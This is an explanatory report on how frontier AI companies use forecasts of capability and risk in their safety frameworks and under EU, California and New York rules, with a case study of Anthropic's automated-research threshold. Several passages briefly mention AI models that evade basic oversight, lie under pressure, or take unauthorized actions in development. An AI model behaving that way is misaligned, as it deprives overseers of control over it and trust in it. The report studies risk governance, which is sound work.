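# Forecasts and the decision to go ahead: how frontier AI companies use predictions of capability and risk

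## What does it mean for a forecast to license a decision?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each repeatedly has to decide whether to go ahead with its next model, and decides partly on predictions, because nobody can know beforehand exactly what a model will be able to do, what people will use it for, or what a competitor is about to build. A licensing forecast is a prediction that a company cites as a reason why it may train or release a model. The company making the forecast usually wants to go ahead, so it matters whether the forecast came first and could have changed the decision, or whether the company produced it afterward to justify a choice it had already made.

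Going ahead can mean starting a training run, using a model inside the company, or releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes a similar division, with separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The steps before release carry their own risks. In September 2026, in connection with its Astra model, OpenAI described the danger that a model with strong hacking skills could take unauthorized actions while still in development. Google had already extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Companies have recently paused both training and release. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on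 hold (OpenAI, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The companies set out their rules for such decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's original framework, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes this history and traces the influence of such frameworks on laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by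 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that company frameworks share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models without underestimating their capabilities.

Each framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or a new argument for safety. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these include the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High threshold for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold for models that open a new route. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI was rewriting the document by August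 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets Critical Capability Levels at the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures.

A rule-out is a finding that a model has not reached a threshold, and important decisions depend on it. Under its framework, Google treats a model that reaches none of the framework's levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed for serious harm.

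### What the companies have to predict

Some forecasts are about capability, either how much stronger the next model will be or how much more people will get out of the present one. OpenAI, for instance, calls for extra protections during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical threshold as well as for models that have already reached it. Capability forecasts can be checked a few months later, when anyone who kept the forecast can compare it with the model's test score.

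Forecasts of harm are harder to check. A model may have a dangerous ability and still do no damage, because the safeguards hold or because few people try to misuse it, so a company also has to estimate how likely the damage is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series assessing catastrophic risk from the company's models, gives such estimates in words. It says severe misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely" to run through a model's behavior unnoticed. Suppose one reader takes those words to mean a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe this year and another takes them to mean one in ten. A year without a catastrophe would do little to show which reading is right, since it is only about 1.1 times as likely on the first as on the second.

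A company may argue that holding back would achieve little because a rival will soon release something just as dangerous. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Whether a promise applies can also depend on a forecast about rivals. Anthropic undertakes to delay a highly capable model if it lacks a strong argument for safety, but in one of the scenarios it lists, this applies only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Forecasts about rivals can be self-fulfilling, since two companies may each go ahead because they expect the other to.

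A company can rely on all of these claims at once. It can argue that the model probably cannot do the dangerous thing, that the safeguards will probably stop it if it can, and that a competitor's model would have done the same if the safeguards fail. Each claim is a fallback for the one before, which makes the whole argument stronger if the claims are sound. It also means that refuting a single forecast may not change the decision, because the company can still rely on the others.

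### Why a rule-out is partly a forecast

A rule-out is partly a forecast. The tests show that the model falls short of the threshold on a particular day in the hands of particular testers, but the decision concerns a model that the public may use for months or years. What people can do with the model can grow even if the model itself doesn't change, because they will find better prompts, connect it to new tools, and write better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through long tasks and check its own output). Where the company permits it, they will also train the model further.

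Testers try to anticipate this through elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. OpenAI aims to test with its strongest settings, the best scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

A simplified sum shows where the forecast comes in. Call the measured ability M, the ability that the testers failed to draw out U, and the gain from users' methods before the next round of tests G. If T is the threshold, the rule-out holds for the whole period only if

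M + U + G < T.

Tests supply M, but someone has to estimate U, and G lies in the future. Real abilities do not sit on one scale, which makes estimating harder. The usual remedy is a safety margin between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the level thought to be dangerous. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little short of its critical levels in case a model reaches those levels before the next assessment. The margin has to be wide enough to cover both U and G, so choosing its width also requires a forecast.

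The companies have been fairly open about how rough these estimates can be. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the buffer its policy then called for, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold scale-up. It had relied instead on observation and "rough predictions". It judged the resulting risk minimal, which was reasonable for models a long way from the thresholds, because when M is far below T, almost any sensible guess about U and G gives the same answer.

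When a model is close to a threshold, the decision depends on guesses. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A company may also be unable to rule out a dangerous capability even though nobody has shown that the model has it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model has them.

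### How a forecast can stand to a decision

In the best case, the company's decision depends on the forecast. A forecast that supports the company's plan still meets this standard if a worse one would have stopped the plan. Even when a company visibly slows down, it can be hard to tell how much the forecast mattered. OpenAI attributed its slower pace in August 2026 to both a security incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities, and nobody outside the company can say whether the evidence alone would have slowed it down.

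A forecast can also be honest and yet come from people who hope for one answer. This is what "motivated forecasting" usually means: the result drifts, knowingly or not, toward what the forecaster or employer wants. For example, a team looks for faults in its test after an alarming score but not after a reassuring one, so it finds the faults that made the model look dangerous and misses the ones that made it look safe.

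A company may also have several forecasts and cite the one that suits it. If it always cites the lowest estimate of risk, it will understate the risk even if every forecaster is unbiased. For example, if five people make independent estimates that scatter around the truth in a bell curve, the lowest will on average fall about 1.2 standard deviations below the truth.

Finally, someone may write the forecast after the decision is settled. By then the launch has a date, customers have signed, and the release needs an assessment. Such an assessment may still be correct, but it gives a reader no information about whether the model is safe. If the company would have declared the model safe whatever the evidence, it is as likely to do so for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

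All of these can look identical from outside the company. The public usually gets a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its test results and its reasons for release. The company keeps its discarded estimates private, along with any record of the meeting where somebody picked the date. The final judgment is also made internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make it, and at OpenAI the leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group. Anthropic also redacts the public versions of its Risk Reports, partly to protect security and trade secrets, although at least 200 employees see the full text.

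Publication dates are not much help either, because an analysis published after a decision may have been done before it. Anthropic, for example, allows itself up to 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. The public record may also understate how often forecasts have led a company to stop, since a model that was quietly shelved may never get a system card. The people involved may not know their own motives, and someone who has spent a year on a model and owns shares in the company is badly placed to say how the case for release would look to an outsider.

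### Four questions that do not depend on motive

It is more useful to ask about things that leave a trace.

1. Does the forecast carry a date earlier than the decision?
2. Did the company fix the threshold before it saw the results?
3. Could the answer have stopped the plan?
4. Did anyone without a stake in the answer make the forecast or check it?

If a company approves a release in June but had already made it very costly to cancel by April, the decision should be dated to April. Fixed thresholds should still be open to change, since tests do turn out to be badly designed. Google may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Such a change is easier to trust when the same reason would have applied to a reassuring result. Evidence that a forecast could have stopped the plan includes a stated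 consequence and a person with the power to impose it. A past case in which someone did so is stronger evidence.

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a model on June 1. In January its safety team sets an alarm at 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, because it thinks a score of 80 would mean the model could really help a novice trying to make a pathogen. In March the team predicts a score of 45 at launch and a gain of 10 points over the following six months as users' tools improve. On May 10 the sales department announces the release date. On May 20 the model scores 64. The team reviews the test, finds that several questions have answers on public websites, drops those questions, and gets a score of 55. In the system card, Larkfield reports the score as 55 and predicts that the model will stay below 80 for six months.

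The March forecast came before the decision, but Larkfield does not cite it. That forecast was also 19 points too low, which is a reason to doubt the 10-point estimate of later gains. The forecast in the system card came after the announcement. The alarm threshold stayed at 60, but the test changed after the team saw a bad score. Larkfield does better on whether the answer could have stopped the plan, because its policy requires a delay for a score above 60, and it delayed an earlier model under the same rule. It also asked a university biologist with no stake in the company to review the dropped questions. She agreed that they were too easy, but nobody asked her whether any of the remaining questions were unfairly hard.

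The 55 is weak evidence for releasing the model, because Larkfield looked for errors in only one direction. None of this shows bad faith, and the model may well be safe, since even the original 64 plus 10 points is under 80. Larkfield could give the biologist the whole test without the model's answers, let her strike out bad questions of either kind, and score the rest. If the new score were 62, the company's own rule would require it to give up the June date.

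## Where do the companies' safety policies rely on forecasts?

Real safety frameworks also rely on forecasts like Larkfield's guess that better tools would add 10 points in six months. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each tied their testing to effective compute, a measure of progress that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic would test after every fourfold rise, Google after every sixfold rise and OpenAI after every doubling. None of the three still uses its figure. They still have to predict how fast their models will improve, but they now do so mostly in words and seldom have to give a date or publish the prediction.

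### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed never to train a model it was not ready to handle. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. The tests for level 3 were meant to raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of danger. Anthropic would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

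The margin had to be wider than the interval because a model can pass the alarm level just after a test. Suppose a model falls barely short of the alarm level on one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, so it may have almost four times the effective compute of a model at the alarm level. The dangerous level is at six times. That leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, which Anthropic wanted so that training could safely continue during the weeks testers need for their work.

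If a model set off the alarm before the level 3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would begin the promised pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to level 3, training would wait for the security measures. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic had also planned for the opposite error, in which tests had underestimated a released model. It would then stop supplying the model to new customers.

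Anthropic also promised a more direct forecast. Before committing itself to each training run, the company would predict the model's capabilities, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. But these forecasts were internal and "not hard commitments", and their only stated purpose was to inform people such as executives and the board. A high probability of reaching level 3 would not by itself have delayed anything. The public text did include one loose prediction, that the level 3 requirements might start to bind "in the next year or two". Anthropic activated its level 3 protections 20 months later, in May 2025.

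### How long a sixfold margin lasts

How much time a margin buys depends on how fast models improve. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, then after t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). Setting this equal to k and solving for t gives the time that a k-fold rise takes:

t = 12 · ln(k) / ln(g) months.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, uses illustrative numbers to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold rise overall. At double that rate, two years' growth would happen in one, for an 81-fold rise. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic estimated that actual progress from 2018 to 2024 was about 35-fold a year. It multiplied 4.2 for computing power by 2.8 for algorithms and by an informal 3 for improvements made after the main training. The ninefold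 example leaves out that last factor, and without it the earlier estimate falls to about 12-fold, so the example is not a sign that Anthropic thinks progress has slowed.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Fourfold rise (time between tests) | Sixfold rise (whole margin) | Last 1.5-fold (room left in the worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 35-fold | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
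| 81-fold (double the 9-fold rate) | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,225-fold (double the 35-fold rate) | 2.3 months | 3.0 months | 0.7 months |

Testing at every fourfold rise has a real advantage over testing by the calendar. The tests come round sooner when progress is faster, and nobody has to predict the speed to know when the next one is due. But the testers work in calendar time. If they need t months and training continues while they work, the margin has to be at least

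4 · g^(t/12).

With two months of testing, the margin must be at least 5.8-fold at ninefold growth and 8.3-fold at 81-fold growth, so a sixfold margin is just enough at the slower rate and too small at the faster one. With one month of testing, which was roughly Anthropic's later target, sixfold is enough at both rates. Choosing a sixfold margin therefore depends on a forecast of the growth rate, even if nobody wrote it down. A company could avoid relying on that forecast by stopping the run during every test, but the margin was meant to make stopping unnecessary.

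The forecast matters even more for safeguards, which can take much longer to build than tests take to run. A company that expects ninefold growth will plan on nearly ten months between the alarm and the danger. If growth turns out to be 81-fold, it has less than five. Growth is most likely to exceed the forecast when a model can automate AI research, one of the abilities the companies are watching for, because such a model would speed up the growth of effective compute. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly a doubling in the rate of progress, so crossing it in that way would halve the time that every such margin provides. A company that extrapolated from past growth would then overestimate how long it had to prepare its safeguards.

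The calculation also assumes that abilities rise fairly smoothly with effective compute, which may not be true. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models. If an ability appears abruptly, a test for weaker versions of it may find nothing until the model is already dangerous, and a wider margin would not necessarily help.

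### From a fixed margin to "informal forecasts"

Anthropic replaced the first policy in October 2024 and dropped the sixfold margin. The company explained in its changelog that specific methods can go out of date, and that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" for confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger for testing but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Staff would instead have to use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

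The scientific reason has some merit. A factor of six was more precise than anyone's knowledge justified, and Anthropic had not designed all its tests to provide that margin. But uncertainty about how wide the margin needs to be is at least as good a reason to widen it as to drop the number. After the change, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 and objected that vaguer descriptions had replaced precise ones.

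The longer calendar interval is easier to defend. It was meant to catch improvements made after the main training, which Anthropic informally estimated at threefold a year, or about 1.7-fold over six months. Even at double that rate, the six-month improvement would be threefold, still well inside the old margin.

By version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic relied on forecasts in two ways when ruling out that a model would reach a capability threshold. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which requires a forecast of how much those enhancements would normally advance. Anthropic also wanted to allow for the possibility that someone would modify or steal the model in the months after testing and improve it, though it conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

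A separate clause covered the other forecast. To rule out that a model had reached a threshold, Anthropic's staff had to identify the main threats, run tests, show that they had drawn out the model's abilities, and make "informal forecasts" of whether more training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing. In a footnote, Anthropic described these as estimates of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks next time. It said it would try to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments". This implies that they were not yet reliable enough for such judgments, even though staff had to use them in ruling out a threshold.

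This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself. If it could not make the case, it would apply the stronger safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold. An unreliable forecast should therefore have counted against deciding that those safeguards were unnecessary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were left to judge whether it did. Anthropic did not tell them what probability counted as "unlikely", and the forecasting clause did not require anyone to compare the forecasts with the later results. If the staff predicted that a score of 30 would rise to 40 and it rose to 60, the clause did not require them to allow for a bigger error the next time.

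When a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic allowed the officer to restore a margin by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it was optional and relied on someone recognizing that the model was close to the threshold.

### What Anthropic asks of its forecasts now

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version has neither a fourfold interval nor a clause on forecasting. The main document is now the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Under the heading "Looking forward", the company commits to outlining its plans for monitoring and reducing the risks. It could meet this commitment by listing planned safeguards, without predicting what its next model will be able to do.

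Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can still depend on a forecast. The company will treat the threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, so a prediction could help trigger it before the doubling has happened. Anthropic must also judge whether the trend would lead to still more acceleration. It has revised this threshold more than once and admits that it has been hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

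A Risk Report is also a kind of forecast, because Anthropic wants each one to stay applicable for several months. The report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that, so a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old. In that time effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the ninefold rate and by a factor of 13 at the 81-fold rate. Anthropic partly covers this period with separate analyses, which it must produce when it releases a significantly more capable model and for the riskier internal models mentioned earlier. Both requirements apply only once the company itself judges that something has changed.

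If Anthropic started using a model internally between two reports, and no report would otherwise cover that decision, the company has to discuss how it made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable given what the company has learned since. An honest review could reveal a bad forecast if someone recorded the forecast at the time.

Anthropic already gives target dates and confidence levels for some of its safety projects. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding such weaknesses. It gave a target date of January 1, 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, 2026, after comparing the system with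 bounties that had run from April to September. Predicting the progress of its own project is easier for a company than predicting what a new model will do, partly because it can add staff if the project runs late. Still, there is no obvious obstacle to forecasting capabilities in the same format, for example "we have moderate confidence that no model of ours will reach this threshold before July."

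### Google's alert thresholds

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Each of these "early warning evaluations" would have a pass mark that showed when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round. To set the mark, testers have to forecast how far a model will get between rounds. With a sixfold interval, the buffer between the pass mark and the critical level would have to be more than sixfold to cover the worst case, but Google promised only that it would be adequate. Google also said it intended to forecast when models would reach the critical levels, to help it prepare.

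Google removed both intervals in version 3.1, published in April 2026. It now carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for later versions of the model if their new abilities could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The old pass marks have become the alert thresholds mentioned earlier, which may be based on expert opinion and other information as well as test results.

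Google does recognize the problem with a fixed buffer. Under its framework, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer big enough. A company that underestimates that rate will see less need for these changes. The word "may" also leaves them to Google's discretion, and the framework does not specify how to measure the rate of progress or what rate would be too fast.

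The April 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to discover relevant details of its surroundings and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this last level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for more protection, as in Anthropic's older policy.

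Tracked levels could reduce the need for forecasting. The company can watch for the lesser ability and treat it as a sign of what may come next, instead of predicting when a model will be able to help cause a severe biological attack. Google uses early warning tests for the tracked levels too, although it defines alert thresholds only for the critical ones. However, nobody knows how far apart the levels are. The lower level is a useful warning if most models take a year to get from one to the other, but a model might also pass both in a single training run.

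Google has also replaced one of its predictions with an observation. In 2024, its lower critical level for AI research covered a model that could significantly accelerate research if a leading lab used it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In the 2026 version, a model reaches the corresponding level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. This is easier to verify because Google no longer has to guess the effects of wide use. But Google can confirm it only once the acceleration is under way, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold, which now relies on the forecast.

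### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies its High and Critical thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step", as OpenAI put it in September 2026.

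A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, which can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

OpenAI once planned to do more forecasting. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, it promised to forecast how the risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safety and security measures, and to test its models whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In the 2025 version, the clearest duty to forecast is the condition, mentioned earlier, that a model needs protections during development if OpenAI expects it to reach the Critical level. The company does not say how it will make this forecast, how likely the outcome has to be, or whether anyone outside will see the result, so an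 internal memo with a sentence of reasoning might be enough.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. Because a forecast of Critical capability could trigger an expensive halt, the company may have an incentive to forecast a level just below it. That is a strong reason to want the forecast written down, with a probability, before the training run begins.

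OpenAI reached this point with its Astra model in 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 7 the company had failed to rule out Critical cyber capabilities and was slowing the model down. On September 1, OpenAI announced that the model met the threshold. It thus acted at least 25 days before it gave the model the rating, which is what a warning system should allow. However, the warning came from failing to rule out these capabilities in a model that already existed, not from a forecast made before training.

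OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains a different kind of forecast, of misaligned behavior. OpenAI made it by simulating the model's deployment with traffic from its internal coding tool. The company can check this forecast against the model's behavior in real use, which is an advantage over forecasts of catastrophe, which will hopefully never be tested that way.

OpenAI had apparently not published its rewrite of the framework by early December. When it rated Astra in September, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement.

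### Meta, xAI and the graders

In its February 2025 framework, Meta rated a model by whether it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Meta would stop developing a model at the top risk level and would not release one at the level below. To apply this test, the company has to predict what attackers could achieve both with and without the model. If it overestimates what they can already do without the model, the model will look less dangerous than it is. Meta did not commit to estimating when a model would reach either level.

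xAI's August 2025 risk policy set firmer numbers. For example, a model was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about chemical and biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the tests could check these figures. But they describe how the present model behaves with its safeguards on, and don't require xAI to predict what the next one will be able to do.

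Outside graders have given all these frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice of all the others would still have scored only 52 percent. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range.

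These grades predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. SaferAI grades companies on whether they have written down a sound procedure, so a company could score well and still make poor predictions. A company with an excellent forecaster could also score badly if it never publishes the forecaster's work.

### What the law requires

The clearest duty to forecast comes from the European Union. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and they can choose to show compliance by following the Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range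 of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or forecasts produced with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

Signatories also need a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. To set it, they have to consider how much a model might improve after the assessment (G in the previous section's sum) and how much ability the testers may have failed to draw out (U). They should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which none of the company policies described above requires. When a company reports on a model to the EU's AI Office, it has to name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. Naming these conditions in advance will make it harder for the company to explain them away if they occur.

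The duty has weaknesses. Each company defines its own tiers, and a range such as "2027 to 2031" would be hard to prove wrong. The AI Office receives the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. The Code has no separate penalty for a badly wrong estimate. But companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, and a regulator with two or three years of estimates could see whether a company's models keep arriving earlier than it expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

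California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and how they assess whether a model has reached them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require them to estimate when a model will cross a threshold. It does involve prediction in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

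The California law does, however, forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which can include forecasts. Fines run up to a million dollars for each violation, but the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A company that honestly expected a model to fall short of a threshold is unlikely to be fined for being wrong, but it might be if it published a reassuring figure when its own staff had predicted the opposite. Dated internal forecasts would be important evidence in such a case, which may unfortunately discourage companies from keeping them.

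New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, and like that law, it does not require companies to estimate when their models will reach a threshold.

The main forecasts in the policies and laws compare as follows.

| Who makes the forecast | What they forecast | Dated? | Numerical? | Published? | What follows if it is wrong |
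|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | A model's capabilities, before each training run | Due before the run | A likelihood of reaching the next level | No | If a model overshoots: lock down the weights, review the failure, change the policy |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Rise in test results before the next round | Covers the time to the next round | No | Not required; summaries of the wider assessment only | Nothing specific to the forecast |
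| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Whether the rate of AI progress will double | No | Yes, a doubling | Risk Report covers whether the threshold is crossed | Nothing specific to the forecast |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Whether a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment | No | Not required | Not required | Google may test more often or move the alert threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Whether a model in development will reach Critical | No | No | Not required | Nothing specific to the forecast |
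| Meta, 2025 framework | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | No | No | Not required | Nothing specific to the forecast |
| xAI, 2025 policy | No forecast of capability | – | – | – | – |
| Signatories of the EU Code | When a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far | Yes, a range is enough | Yes, as dates or probabilities | To the AI Office; the public may see a summary | No separate penalty; yearly review of the framework |
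| Large developers under California's SB 53 | Foreseeable catastrophic risk | No | No | Summaries | Fines for misleading statements, with an exemption for reasonable ones in good faith |
| Large developers under New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | No | No | Similar to California | No separate penalty for an honest error |

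## How did Anthropic decide that its models could not yet automate AI research?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do the job of a junior AI researcher. If it could, it would cross a capability threshold the company called AI R&D-4. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole. Both thresholds were meant to guard against a feedback loop in which AI helps people build better AI so quickly that safety work falls behind.

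Anthropic published three assessments of this danger between February and August, and concluded each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. Over the same months, its best tests stopped being informative and it redefined the threshold three times.

### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic usually gave a model research tasks that a capable junior researcher could manage. A model that failed them couldn't replace the researcher. By February this method had almost stopped working, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows. One task was to speed up the code that trains a small language model. An expert made the code run 4 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it run 34 times faster. On a set of scaled-down research projects, a score below 0.60 would have shown that the model had not reached the threshold, but it scored 0.61. It still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing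 a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66 percent of the harder checks and needed to pass 90 percent. But Anthropic decided that most of the tests no longer helped to show that a model was below the threshold.

Another result showed how much a model's score can depend on its scaffolding, the software around it. The task was to optimize a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs AI calculations on a chip. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard scaffolding and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. Tests with only the standard scaffolding would therefore have missed that the model could pass the 40-hour mark.

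That left the opinions of people who used the model. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted only the five in the minority to clarify their views. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In its main summary, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

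Anthropic had a reason to go back to the five, because several of them had given inconsistent answers. Some had said, for example, that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic also printed the original split of eleven, three and two later in the same document. Its other evidence included staff complaints that the model lacked taste and lost track of large codebases, and records of internal use in which it failed at real tasks that a new researcher would have found straightforward.

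Anthropic could probably have reported the five affirmative answers unchanged and reached the same conclusion, though the result would have been less tidy. It had set no pass mark for the survey, but it expected a model at the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of the company's research areas, and five out of sixteen does not clearly meet that description.

The result is also less reassuring because it doesn't show how unlikely the respondents thought replacement was. The question was whether replacement was more likely than not, so anyone who put the chance below 50 percent counted as a no. The result would have been 0 of 16 whether all sixteen people put the chance at 30 percent or at 1 percent. A company might reasonably hesitate to release a model at 30 percent but not at 1 percent.

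Checking only the alarming answers causes a different problem, because the errors that remain all make the model look weaker than the staff really think it is. Imagine a survey of 20 people in which, if everyone thought carefully, five would answer yes and fifteen would answer no. One person in five misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer, so the company first gets seven yeses, of which four are right and three are mistakes. When it goes back to those seven people, the three who were mistaken change their answers. That leaves four yeses, because the company never rechecks the one person who said no by mistake. The follow-up was still worth doing, since four is closer than seven to the correct count of five.

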